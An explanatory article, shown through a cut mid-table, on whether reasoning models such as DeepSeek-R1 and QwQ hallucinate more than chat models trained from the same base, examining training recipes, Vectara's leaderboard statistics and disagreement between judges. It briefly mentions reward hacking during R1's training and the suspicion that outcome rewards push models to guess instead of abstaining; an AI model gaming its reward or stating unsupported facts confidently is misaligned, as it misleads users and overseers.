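# Hallucination rates of reasoning models and of chat models trained from the same base

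## How one base model becomes two models, and what a hallucination rate counts

A large language model is a program that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Sometimes it writes a statement that is false or unsupported by the material it was given, as fluently as it writes everything else. Researchers call such a statement a hallucination. Since late 2024, developers have been releasing chat models, which answer directly, alongside reasoning models, which first write a long chain of thought, often thousands of tokens. In several cases, the developer made both by further training the same network in two different ways.

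If the reasoning model in such a pair makes things up more often than the chat model, the training that turned it into a reasoning model is an obvious possible cause. Early in 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3*, a post by Vectara, which sells software for answering questions from a customer's documents, reported a hallucination rate of 14.3% for the reasoning model and 3.9% for the chat model. How much such a gap shows depends on how the two models came to differ and what the rates are percentages of.

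### The kinds of training

Pretraining comes first and uses nearly all the computing power. The developer feeds the network trillions of tokens of text and adjusts its parameters to make it better at predicting the next token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that pretraining took 2.664 million of the model's 2.788 million processor hours, and that the training that turned the result into an assistant took about 5,000. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may answer or continue with a list of similar questions.

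Everything after that is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer shows the model prompts paired with the desired answers and adjusts it to make those answers more probable. The model therefore learns to imitate the style, length and caution of the examples as well as their content.

Preference training needs no model answer, only a judgment about which of two answers is better. The judge can be a person or another language model. From many such judgments the developer usually trains a reward model, a network that gives any answer a score, and then uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. (Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, skips the reward model and adjusts the language model on the pairs themselves.)

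In reinforcement learning with outcome rewards, a program replaces the judge. The model writes a complete response, and the program compares the final answer with the known one or runs the code against tests. For mathematics problems, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else in *DeepSeek-R1*. The correctness reward does not depend on the steps leading to the answer.

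The algorithm that DeepSeek uses to turn such rewards into training, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), grades on a curve. For each question the model writes a group of responses, 16 in R1's case, and each response gets an "advantage":

advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If 4 of the 16 responses are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the right responses more probable and the wrong ones less probable. A response ending in "I don't know" would get the same −0.58 as a confident error, which is why some people suspect that outcome rewards encourage guessing.

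### DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1

Both models were trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which it says came from plain web pages and e-books.

DeepSeek released the chat model, V3, in December 2024. Its post-training began with supervised fine-tuning on 1.5 million examples. For creative writing, role-play and simple question answering, an older DeepSeek model wrote the responses and human annotators checked them. For mathematics, coding and logic, DeepSeek built the examples with the help of an internal R1 model. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, R1's solutions were accurate but suffered from "overthinking, poor formatting, and excessive length". DeepSeek therefore trained a separate expert model for each domain on a mixture of ordinary solutions and R1's solutions.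 It then sampled responses from these models and kept the ones that were accurate and concise.

Reinforcement learning came next, and it too made V3 less of a plain chat model than the label suggests, because V3 received outcome rewards as its reasoning sibling did. Where fixed rules could check an answer, as with a boxed result in mathematics or a program with test cases, DeepSeek used those rules as the reward. For free-form questions with a known answer, a reward model decided whether the response matched it. For prompts with no definite answer, such as creative writing, the reward model scored quality alone.

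R1 followed on 20 January 2025, according to the release notice from DeepSeek (2025); Vectara's post misdates it to 10 January. Guo and colleagues first made an experimental model, R1-Zero, by training V3-Base for 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, without any fine-tuning. They gave equal weight to two rewards, one for a correct result and one for putting the reasoning between the prescribed markers. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but the chains of thought were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and the model was weak at writing and open-domain question answering. DeepSeek made R1 itself in four stages.

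1. *Cold start.* DeepSeek fine-tuned the model on thousands of examples of long reasoning. R1-Zero had written the originals. DeepSeek kept those with a correct final answer and a readable format, and V3 then rewrote them in a more conversational style. There was no reinforcement learning at this stage.

2. *Reasoning reinforcement learning.* The rewards were rule-based: correctness and format, plus a bonus for the share of the chain of thought in the right language. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes this stage as aimed exclusively at reasoning tasks.

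3. *A second, much larger fine-tuning.* DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples. Some 600,000 were reasoning problems for which the model from the previous stage had written several solutions, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones. The other 200,000 or so covered writing, factual questions, translation and the like, and DeepSeek took part of them straight from V3's own fine-tuning data.

4. *Mixed reinforcement learning.* This ran for 1,700 steps. Outcome rewards on reasoning problems continued, and general prompts with preference rewards joined them only in the last 400 steps. Guo and colleagues kept that part short because they found that more of it led to reward hacking, where the model learns to please the reward model without getting better at the task.

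Strictly speaking, only the second and fourth stages used outcome rewards. But DeepSeek also chose reasoning examples for the two fine-tuning stages by whether their final answers were correct, so correctness influenced those stages too. The preference rewards again came from V3. DeepSeek had V3 compare each pair of answers four times, and trained the reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. V3's instructions for judging included finding and correcting inaccurate information, so the helpfulness reward did include some check on facts.

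DeepSeek used outcome rewards for questions about mathematics, code, science and logic, but not for summarizing news articles. If these rewards made R1 worse at staying within a source text, the effect must have spread from those tasks to summarization. That is possible, but it is a stronger claim than saying that DeepSeek rewarded bad summaries.

### QwQ and Qwen2.5

The other family comes from Qwen, the model team of the Chinese company Alibaba. Its chat model is Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, made from the base model Qwen2.5-32B. Qwen fine-tuned its Qwen2.5 models on more than a million examples. It then sampled answers to new questions in mathematics, coding, logic and instruction following, and built about 150,000 DPO pairs, each with one answer that passed the quality checks and one that failed. So correctness shaped this chat model too, though by a different method from V3's. Finally, Qwen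 used reinforcement learning against a reward model. The labelling criteria for the reward model included conciseness, but the first was truthfulness, which required answers to be factually accurate and to contain nothing that the supplied context fails to support.

Two reasoning releases have nearly the same name. One of them, QwQ-32B, came out in March 2025. Alibaba Cloud (2025) and Qwen's model card, *QwQ-32B*, both give Qwen2.5-32B as its base model. Qwen only outlined the training, which began from a "cold-start checkpoint" whose data Qwen did not describe. The next stage was reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, with a verifier for final answers and a server that ran the programs. A short stage for general abilities followed, with a general reward model and some rule-based verifiers. The outline resembles R1's but does not give the amounts of data or the number of steps.

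The earlier release, QwQ-32B-Preview, is a different model, and we can't assume it was trained with the March recipe. Its model card, *QwQ-32B-Preview*, calls it an "experimental research model" and warns that it may switch languages unexpectedly or reason in circles without reaching a conclusion. If the preview was trained from the finished chat model instead of directly from the base, any loss of faithfulness would mean that later training had weakened a habit that earlier training had instilled. A hallucination rate for "QwQ" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of the two models the tester ran.

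### What a shared base controls for

A reasoning model and a chat model trained from the same base have the same architecture and size. They were also pretrained on the same text, so they had the same factual knowledge when post-training began. This avoids the largest objection to comparing a reasoning model from one company with a chat model from another.

In post-training, chat and reasoning models from the same base get fine-tuning examples that differ in content and number, and different preference rewards. Qwen published its truthfulness criterion for the Qwen2.5 chat models, but its outline of QwQ-32B mentions only "general" rewards. DeepSeek's V3 learned from an internal R1, and R1 learned from V3's data and judgments. Vectara calls V3 the "predecessor" of R1, which is right about the release dates but misleading about the training. Both models were trained with outcome rewards, and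 they differ in the amount of that training, in the long chain of thought, and in much else.

A difference in summary length can produce a gap in hallucination rates by itself. Suppose two models each get 2% of their statements wrong, with errors independent of one another, and a tester marks a whole summary as bad if it contains even one unsupported statement. A summary with n statements then has a 1 − 0.98ⁿ chance of being marked bad, which is about 6% for three statements and 11% for six. A model that writes six statements per summary therefore looks nearly twice as unreliable as one that writes three, although both have the same error rate per statement. This could affect a comparison of V3 and R1, because DeepSeek deliberately kept V3's answers short, but whether R1's summaries are actually longer would have to be measured.

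The settings used during testing also complicate the comparison. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the user decides how to pick one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while a higher "temperature" makes less probable ones more likely to be picked. Qwen recommends a temperature of 0.6 for QwQ-32B and advises against greedy decoding, which can make the model repeat itself endlessly. Using greedy decoding for both QwQ-32B and its chat sibling therefore goes against Qwen's advice, but following the advice for each model changes the settings as well as the model. Prompts raise the same difficulty, because Guo and colleagues found that putting worked examples in the prompt consistently makes R1 perform worse.

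In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared each reasoning model, where they could, with the exact model its training started from. For R1 they used V3 instead of V3-Base, because V3-Base was too expensive to run and nobody offered online access to it. Base models do not reliably answer in the expected form, so Yao and colleagues gave theirs three worked examples to follow.

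They also sorted reasoning models by training recipe: fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning alone, and fine-tuning alone on another model's reasoning. This is a useful precaution because "reasoning model" describes how a model answers, and several quite different kinds of training can produce that behavior. R1 and QwQ-32B belong to the first group. According to a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, researchers still disagree about whether models in that group hallucinate more. A difference in hallucination rate between two models trained from the same base is a reason to look for an effect of outcome rewards, but it does not yet measure that effect.

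### Two meanings of hallucination, and three rates

Suppose a news item says only that the Eiffel Tower closed on Monday because of a strike, and a model summarizes it as "The 330-metre Eiffel Tower closed on Monday because of a strike." The height is right, but it is not in the source. This is a faithfulness hallucination, a statement that the supplied text does not support. It is benign because a reader would accept it. Now suppose someone asks the model when the tower opened, without supplying a document, and it replies "1899". The tower opened in 1889, so this is a factual hallucination, a false statement about the world from the model's memory.

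A summary can also be faithful to its source but false. If the news item had placed the tower in Lyon, a summary that repeated the mistake would be both. Vectara measures how well the source passage supports each summary, so R1's 14.3% reflects unfaithfulness to the source, not the share of its statements that are untrue.

For summaries the usual rate is

faithfulness hallucination rate = summaries flagged / summaries produced

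A summary with several unsupported statements counts the same as a summary with one, and a harmless addition counts as much as an invented death toll. The denominator excludes texts that the model declines to summarize.

Questions from memory need more bookkeeping, because there are three things a model can do. Let C be the number of correct answers, W the number of wrong ones and A the number of abstentions, where the model says it does not know or declines to answer. Two different fractions both go by the name of hallucination rate:

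wrong answers over all questions = W / (C + W + A)

wrong answers over wrong answers plus abstentions = W / (W + A)

The first is the chance that a user who asks a question gets a false answer. The second is the share of questions the model didn't answer correctly on which it gave a false answer instead of abstaining.

Here are invented counts for two models that each face the same 1,000 questions.

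| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong / all | Wrong / (wrong + abstained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 600 | 300 | 100 | 30% | 75% |
| Model Y | 300 | 350 | 350 | 35% | 50% |

By the first fraction Model X hallucinates less, and by the second it hallucinates a good deal more. There is no error in either column. The two fractions are tied together by a simple identity:

W / (C + W + A) = (share of questions not answered correctly) × W / (W + A)

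For Model X that is 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30, and for Model Y it is 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.35. Model X has more knowledge but abstains less often when it lacks an answer, and in the first fraction the extra knowledge more than offsets the lower abstention. Training could easily push the two factors in opposite directions, for instance by improving recall while discouraging abstention.

Some studies use neither fraction. Yao and colleagues report plain accuracy, C / (C + W + A), and treat a fall in accuracy as a rise in hallucination. Model X scores 60% on that measure and the other model 30%, but "I don't know" counts against a model as much as an invented answer does. The second fraction can also mislead in extreme cases. A model that answered 990 of the 1,000 questions correctly and got the other ten wrong would have a rate of 1% by the first fraction and 100% by the second.

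## The gap on Vectara's summarization leaderboard

The rates of 14.3% for R1 and 3.9% for V3 come from a public leaderboard that Vectara started in 2023. By August 2025 it ranked more than a hundred models by how often HHEM, Vectara's trained classifier, found something in a summary that the source document did not support.

Vectara sells hallucination detection products, including a commercial version of HHEM, and one of its language models, Mockingbird-2-Echo, ranked fifth in the August 2025 table. The company therefore has a reason to present hallucination as a serious problem and HHEM as the right tool for detecting it. It is less clear why Vectara would want reasoning models in particular to do badly.

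### How the original test worked

According to the August 2025 version of its *Hallucination Leaderboard* project page, Vectara gave each model the same 1,000 short documents, mostly news stories from CNN and the Daily Mail. Vectara prompted each model to act as a chat bot answering questions from data, stick to the passage, and summarize it concisely. The temperature was 0 (greedy decoding) for every model, although Qwen advises against this for QwQ-32B.

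The documents were short. Their median length was about 217 words, and a quarter had 42 words or fewer, according to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) by Tamber, Bao and colleagues, several of whom work at Vectara. A 42-word passage leaves a model very little to condense, so any background it adds stands out.

HHEM then scored each summary against its source, from 0 (unsupported) to 1 (fully supported). In a later description of the leaderboard, Vectara counts any summary that scores below 0.5 as a hallucination.

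For 169 of the 1,000 documents, at least one model refused to write a summary, usually because a content filter reacted to some word in the document. Vectara says it computed the rates on the other 831, which every model had summarized, so a model couldn't improve its rate by declining the difficult ones. GPT-4o's rate of 1.5% doesn't fit this description, because 12 flagged summaries out of 831 would be 1.4% and 13 would be 1.6%. Perhaps Vectara scored some models on nearly all 1,000 documents, which would make the standard errors below about 9% smaller.

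HHEM is far from perfect. Tamber and colleagues tested the open version, a small network of 110 million parameters, on four collections of human-labelled summaries. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on faithful summaries and its accuracy on unfaithful ones, so guessing scores 50%. On whole summaries, HHEM averaged 65.8%. One collection consisted of documents on which detectors, including HHEM, often disagreed, and without it the average is 70.1%. Tamber and colleagues say the leaderboard uses this open version, but the project page lists the commercial one, so the figures may understate the accuracy of the detector Vectara used.

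### The early pairs

Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?*, a follow-up to the first post about R1, compares four reasoning models with chat models from the same developers. The last column gives standard errors calculated from the published rates, as explained below.

| Chat model | Reasoning model | Same base? | Gap (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 3.9% | DeepSeek-R1, 14.3% | Yes | 10.4 | 1.4 |
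| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, 3.0% | QwQ-32B-Preview, 16.1% | Probably | 13.1 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o, 1.5% | o1, 2.4% | Unconfirmed | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (experimental), 1.3% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (experimental), 1.8% | Unconfirmed | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Of these pairs, only DeepSeek's has a fully documented common base. Vectara tested the preview version of QwQ, whose starting point is uncertain, not the QwQ-32B of March 2025. *Reasoning or Not?* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a shared base for OpenAI's pair as a hypothesis that OpenAI has not confirmed. Google's naming suggests that its thinking model is a variant of Flash, but a product name is weak evidence about training.

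All four gaps are in the same direction, but this is weak evidence of a pattern, since four coin flips land alike one time in eight. The difference in their sizes is more notable, with two gaps above ten points and two below one.

In the August 2025 table, DeepSeek R1's summaries averaged 77 words and V3's 88, so greater length can't explain R1's higher hallucination rate. The QwQ preview's summaries, however, were about three times as long as those of its chat counterpart. Refusals don't explain either gap, because both DeepSeek models and both Qwen models answered every time.

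Vectara also published statistics on the HHEM scores used to calculate the DeepSeek hallucination rates. The median was 0.91 for R1 and 0.93 for V3, so the typical summary from either model was well supported. The means were further apart, at 0.82 for R1 and 0.92 for V3, and R1's scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 0.23 compared with 0.06. R1 apparently writes mostly faithful summaries and a minority of poor ones, rather than straying a little in all of them. Vectara guessed that many of the poor summaries are borderline. If so, a different cut-off would have produced a different gap between the two models' hallucination rates.

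The statistics for V3 are not quite consistent, though. If scores have a mean of 0.92 and a standard deviation of 0.06, at most 2% of them can be below 0.5, whatever their distribution (by Cantelli's inequality). Yet V3's published hallucination rate is 3.9%. Either the standard deviation is wrong, or Vectara calculated it on different documents, or the cut-off was higher than 0.5 in early 2025.

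### How much could be chance

A rate measured on 831 documents would come out a little differently on another 831 of the same kind. The standard error estimates how much. For the difference between two rates p₁ and p₂, each from n documents, it is

standard error = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ]

For R1 and V3 this gives a standard error of √(0.0001475 + 0.0000451) = 0.0139, or 1.4 percentage points. The observed gap of 10.4 points is more than seven times as large, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7.7 to 13.1 points. The Qwen gap is about nine standard errors from zero, so chance in the choice of documents does not explain either gap.

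The results for GPT-4o and o1, however, are compatible with no difference between the two models. Roughly 12 of GPT-4o's summaries were flagged, compared with 20 of o1's. The difference in their rates has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points and a confidence interval from −0.4 to 2.2 points.

The formula treats the two samples as independent, but both models summarized the same documents, which could change that verdict. If they tended to fail on the same ones, the estimated difference is more precise than the formula suggests. But with 12 failures for GPT-4o and 20 for o1, the gap would pass the usual 5% significance test only if o1 also failed on at least 10 of the 12 documents GPT-4o failed on, which is a lot of overlap to assume.

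Gemini's chat and thinking versions differ by 0.5 points, which is less than the 0.6-point difference between two releases of the chat model. Vectara lists the experimental 2.0 Flash at 1.3% and a later release, 2.0 Flash 001, at 0.7%.

The standard error does not cover HHEM's own mistakes. Suppose that HHEM catches a share s of the unfaithful summaries and wrongly flags a share f of the faithful ones, and that both shares are the same for both models. Then

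gap in measured rates = (s − f) × gap in true rates

Since s − f is below 1, such mistakes make the measured gap smaller than the true one. To create or exaggerate the DeepSeek gap, HHEM would have to flag R1's summaries more often than V3 summaries of equal faithfulness. A difference in style or type of error could cause that, and only a comparison with other judges would reveal it.

### The DeepSeek gap closed within months

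DeepSeek updated V3 on 24 March 2025 and R1 on 28 May 2025. Vectara tested both updates, which are named V3-0324 and R1-0528 after those dates.

| Release | Hallucination rate | Average words | Unsupported statements per 100 words (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 3.9% | 88 | 0.05 |
| R1 | 14.3% | 77 | 0.20 |
| V3-0324 | 8.0% | 79 | 0.11 |
| R1-0528 | 7.7% | 139 | 0.06 |
| V3.1 | 5.5% | 78 | 0.07 |

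The gap has disappeared between the updated models. The reasoning model's hallucination rate is now 0.3 points lower than the chat model's, with a standard error of 1.3 points. R1's rate fell by 6.6 points (about 4.3 standard errors) and V3's rose by 4.1 points (about 3.5 standard errors), so both changes are well outside sampling error.

The last column adjusts for length, which reverses the order. It inverts the formula for several independent statements. If errors fall evenly and independently through a text, the expected number per 100 words is −ln(1 − rate) divided by the average length in hundreds of words. R1-0528 wrote much longer summaries than V3-0324, and HHEM flagged about as many of them, so by this estimate R1-0528 made roughly half as many unsupported statements per 100 words. The estimate is rough because errors probably cluster in practice and summary lengths vary a lot.

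V3-0324 and R1-0528 may be a second same-base pair. Their names suggest that DeepSeek gave the same base two new rounds of post-training, but Vectara's page has no training history for these releases, and either could include additional pretraining that its version number doesn't show. V3.1 has no separate reasoning counterpart in the table, so it is useful only for tracking how the family's hallucination rate changed across releases.

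If the updates do go back to V3-Base, they don't fit well with the simple explanation that training for reasoning makes a model less faithful. DeepSeek would have doubled its chat model's hallucination rate by changing how it post-trained the model for chat, and nearly halved its reasoning model's rate while still training it to reason. The original 10.4-point gap would then describe two particular releases from the winter of 2024–25, and would be much weaker evidence about chat and reasoning models in general.

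The rest of the August 2025 table fits that reading. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its high reasoning setting, had one of the lowest rates at 0.8%, while o3 had 6.8%. Several chat models had higher rates than R1, including Claude 3 Sonnet at 16.3% and Mixtral 8x7B at 20.1%. Other choices by developers have affected the rate at least as much as reasoning training may have.

### The harder test of November 2025

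By late 2025, so many models had similar scores at the top of the leaderboard that the old documents no longer separated them. Vectara replaced the collection with more than 7,700 articles on law, medicine, finance, technology, sports and other fields. The articles are up to 32,000 tokens long, and about half are classed as highly complex. One example is a passage from a chip's reference manual about which pins determine the order of boot modes, where a single misplaced digit can make a summary wrong.

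The prompt became stricter too. It tells the model not to infer anything or use its internal knowledge, forbids a preamble, and limits the summary to 20% of the original's length. A model that can't summarize the text has to reply with a fixed sentence. Vectara also now calculates each model's rate on the articles that model summarized, whereas the old test used the same set for every model. Refusing the hardest articles could therefore lower a model's rate, so Vectara publishes the share of articles each model answered and includes only models that answered at least 95% in its chart of the 25 best.

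The detector has changed as well. DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard*, a software agency's 2026 profile of the project, identifies it as HHEM-2.3, a newer commercial version, and notes that the articles are not public. Because the documents, prompt, denominator and detector have all changed, comparing a rate from the old test with one from the new test can't show whether a model has improved.

Most rates were higher on the new documents. On the old ones, GPT-5 had a rate of 1.4% at its high reasoning setting, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had 2.4%. On the new ones, Vectara reports more than 10% for GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1. Gemini 3 Pro, then just released, had 13.6%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Rates were consistently higher on complex articles than on simple ones and generally rose with article length.

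The list of reasoning models above 10% is weak evidence against reasoning, because Vectara picked them as notable "thinking" models, did not count the chat models above 10%, and did not compare each one with its chat sibling. The natural comparison for R1 is the original V3, but Vectara's announcement instead mentions DeepSeek-V3.2, a later release, as one of the models close to the leader. Vectara also refers to the reasoning model only as "Deepseek-R1", which could mean the January release or the May update, and their rates on the old test differed by almost seven points.

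The new test can detect smaller differences between the two models in a pair because it uses about nine times as many articles. For a given pair of rates, this cuts the standard error to about a third of what it was. If both models have rates near 10%, the standard error of the difference is now about 0.5 points, so a one-point difference would be just about detectable.

### Comparisons across generations

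Some comparisons that use figures from the new leaderboard present mismatched models as matched pairs. CodingFleet, a company that offers access to many AI models, published a ranking in 2026 with a table of what it calls the "reasoning tax". The table lists DeepSeek V3.2 at 5.3% as the "base mode" and R1 at 11.3%, 2.1 times as high, as the "reasoning mode". R1 is an earlier model, not a mode of V3.2, so the "reasoning tax" in this table includes any improvement in faithfulness that DeepSeek made between the two releases.

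The next row pairs Grok 3, at 5.8%, with the reasoning version of Grok 4 Fast, at 20.2%. The OpenAI row pairs GPT-5.4, at "~7%", with the older GPT-5, at more than 10%. A footnote says that GPT-5.4 is not on Vectara's leaderboard and cites 8.3% for GPT-5.4 Pro. CodingFleet attributes the increases to long chains of thought that drift from the source. That may be right, but these rows can't support it because each compares two different models.

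The old table shows how much the choice of partner matters. Its DeepSeek releases allow four comparisons of an R1 with a V3:

| Comparison | Reasoning rate ÷ chat rate |
|---|---|
| R1 with V3 | 3.7 |
| R1-0528 with V3 | 2.0 |
| R1 with V3-0324 | 1.8 |
| R1-0528 with V3-0324 | 0.96 |

Depending on which models are compared, the leaderboard shows a much higher hallucination rate for the reasoning model or no increase at all. The two most extreme results come from comparing R1 with V3 and R1-0528 with V3-0324. R1 and V3 are the only documented same-base pair from the same period, though R1-0528 and V3-0324 are probably one too.

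CodingFleet's May 2026 copy of the leaderboard lists eleven recent models, with hallucination rates from 5.5% for GPT-5.4 Mini to 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7, but it contains no new pairs of separately released reasoning and chat models trained from the same base. Some developers now offer answers with and without reasoning in one model, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so some comparisons are now between entries that differ only in whether thinking is on.

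### An independent test on dialogues

The dialogue study by Jin and colleagues, at universities in Macao and Portugal, comes closest to an outside check on the same models. It compared R1 with V3, QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and o1 with GPT-4o. The first two pairs each have a documented common base, the second because the study used QwQ-32B and not the preview version.

The material came from four existing collections: 819 messenger chats (SAMSum), 1,500 everyday spoken dialogues (DialogSum), 800 Chinese customer service conversations (CSDS) and 279 meeting transcripts averaging about 9,000 tokens (QMSum). Jin and colleagues ran all the models through commercial interfaces at their default settings, so their results don't depend on a temperature of 0.

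They did not calculate a hallucination rate. Most of their measures compare a summary with a human-written one. ROUGE-1, for instance, scores the overlap in single words. Two other measures compare the summary with the dialogue itself. Novelty is the share of the summary's words that do not appear in the dialogue, and coverage is the share in passages copied from it. Each cell below gives the chat model's score first, then the reasoning model's.

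| Pair | ROUGE-1, messenger chats | ROUGE-1, spoken dialogues | Novelty, messenger chats | Novelty, meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 / R1 | 47.2 / 43.9 | 41.5 / 37.6 | 0.66 / 0.70 | 0.45 / 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-32B / QwQ-32B | 44.9 / 43.6 | 39.2 / 36.1 | 0.67 / 0.69 | 0.47 / 0.61 |
| GPT-4o / o1 | 47.0 / 45.1 | 40.8 / 38.0 | 0.65 / 0.68 | 0.41 / 0.48 |

The reasoning model used more new words than its partner in all twelve combinations of pair and collection. On the long meetings, the difference was large for DeepSeek and Qwen and smaller for OpenAI, which resembles the pattern on Vectara's leaderboard. A summary can score higher on novelty while staying faithful, for example by using "attorney" where the speaker said "lawyer". But adding facts from memory also raises the score, so the result is what one would expect if R1 and QwQ-32B stray from their sources more often.

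The design may have put the reasoning models at a disadvantage. For the three collections of shorter dialogues, Jin and colleagues put 5 to 20 worked examples in the prompt, a number they chose by testing different amounts on GPT-4o, a chat model. DeepSeek had already found that worked examples make R1 perform worse. But the examples can't explain the whole gap, because it remained on the meeting transcripts, which were too long to leave room for examples. On committee meetings, with questions about specific topics, V3 scored 27.1 on ROUGE-1 and R1 scored 24.2, while Qwen2.5-32B scored 29.0 and QwQ-32B scored 20.3.

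One part of the study does address faithfulness directly. For 100 of the messenger chats, three LLM judges ranked the summaries from all six models on criteria that included consistency, meaning no factual errors or unsupported details. V3 did better than R1 on consistency and Qwen2.5-32B did better than QwQ-32B, while GPT-4o and o1 were about level. This again matches Vectara's pattern, with different judges. However, the judges were V3, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B, the three chat models in the comparison, so each ranked its own summaries against those of its reasoning counterpart. They also ranked by closeness to the human reference, which penalizes a true and supported detail if the reference writer left it out.

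Jin and colleagues also looked for the source of R1's problems in its chains of thought. Three LLM judges scored the chains for the same 100 chats and mostly gave them 4 or 5 out of 5 for staying grounded in the dialogue. Better chains did not reliably go with better summaries, and most correlations were weak and not statistically significant. The one case the study presents in detail is unconvincing, because it marks "I tried to get to the Circle Mall" as a possible hallucination in R1's reasoning when one of the speakers in the dialogue says exactly that.

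The journal version, *Reasoning or not?* by Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), adds an error analysis by human annotators. It separates models whose reasoning is long and repetitive from more concise ones that make logical and factual mistakes. According to the abstract, reasoning models systematically write longer and less faithful summaries. The 2025 figures on length are more mixed, because the reasoning model wrote more in nine of the twelve comparisons, but R1's meeting summaries averaged 207 words, compared with 225 for V3.

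## Human checks and other judges applied to the same summaries

The leaderboard's rates all depend on HHEM's classifications. Vectara also checked R1's and V3's summaries with LLM judges, and then had people check a small sample. R1's hallucination rate was about one and a half times V3's under the LLM judges, compared with nearly four times under HHEM. The people mostly confirmed HHEM's findings that R1 had added something that wasn't in the source, but they found most of the additions acceptable.

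### Google's judges

FACTS Grounding is a Google benchmark that tests whether a model's answers are supported by a supplied document. It uses three LLM judges, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to limit the effect of a judge favoring its own writing. Vectara applied this method to the summaries HHEM had scored and published a rate for each pair of judges.

| Judged by | R1 | V3 | Gap (points) | R1 ÷ V3 |
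|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM | 14.3% | 3.9% | 10.4 | 3.7 |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.37% | 2.99% | 1.38 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.09% | 1.99% | 1.10 | 1.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.89% | 2.69% | 1.20 | 1.4 |

R1 has the higher rate in every row, but the last three rows share judges and summaries, so they are not three independent confirmations. Vectara wrote that R1's rate is "significantly" higher by every method. With the judges, however, each gap is only about 1.5 standard errors. (This again treats the two sets of summaries as independent.)

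The calculation assumes about 1,000 documents instead of the 831 that Vectara describes elsewhere. V3's rate of 2.99% matches 30 summaries out of 1,004, but no whole number of summaries out of 831 would produce it. Vectara's *Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) leaderboard* gives the size of the collection as 1,006.

Vectara describes the FACTS rates as averages over the judges. If this is also true of the rates for pairs of judges, each judge's own rate can be calculated. Claude would have flagged 5.2% of R1's summaries and 3.7% of V3's, GPT-4o 3.6% and 2.3%, and Gemini 2.6% and 1.7%. Switching the judge from Claude to Gemini would then lower R1's rate by 2.6 percentage points, while the difference between R1 and V3 would be at most 1.5 points under any one judge.

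Such differences between judges are common. Tamber and colleagues used three language models to judge the same 511 responses from each of three models. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge, o3-mini had 29 hallucinated responses and Llama 4 Maverick had 72, or 2.5 times as many. With Llama 4 Maverick as the judge, o3-mini still had fewer, but the counts were 94 and 110, a ratio of only 1.2.

OpenAI's o1 had a higher hallucination rate than GPT-4o when scored by HHEM (2.4% against 1.5%), but a lower one when scored by the three pairs of judges (0.90% to 1.39% against 1.39% to 1.89%). Neither method shows a clear difference between the two models. The 0.9-point gap under HHEM is small enough to be chance, and the gaps under the judges are about half a point, or roughly one standard error. Vectara concluded that it was too early to say whether reasoning makes models less faithful.

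HHEM and the judges disagree mainly about R1. Their hallucination rates for V3 are within two percentage points of each other, but their rates for R1 are ten or eleven points apart. A judge that missed the same share of both DeepSeek models' hallucinations would lower both rates without changing their ratio. Either HHEM flagged many faithful R1 summaries, or the judges passed many unfaithful ones.

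### What the cut-off does

HHEM's score is continuous, but the leaderboard only counts how many summaries fall below 0.5, so a small difference in scores can produce a large difference in hallucination rates. Suppose two models each write 100 summaries, of which 90 score 0.93. The other ten score 0.55 for the first model and 0.45 for the second. Their mean scores differ by only 0.01, but the first model's hallucination rate is 0% and the second's is 10%.

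OpenAI's models showed a similar pattern. GPT-4o's scores had a mean of 0.90 and a median of 0.94, and o1's had a mean of 0.89 and a median of 0.93. Despite these small differences, o1's hallucination rate was 60% higher than GPT-4o's.

The cut-off probably doesn't fully explain the DeepSeek results. R1's mean score was 0.10 below V3's, which is too large a difference to come from a few summaries slipping from just above 0.5 to just below it. Still, R1's flagged summaries, which made up 14.3% of the total, can't mostly have scored near zero. With that share flagged, a mean of 0.82 and a standard deviation of 0.23 are only possible if the flagged summaries averaged at least about 0.25. Many of them may well have been borderline, as Vectara guessed, and someone had to read them to find out what was wrong.

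### Fifty pairs read by people

For its follow-up post, Vectara randomly sampled 50 articles for which HHEM had flagged one model's summary but not the other's. Five annotators read both summaries of each article and marked any hallucinations as benign or not.

| | R1 | V3 |
|---|---|---|
| No hallucination | 4 | 31 |
| Benign hallucination | 33 | 7 |
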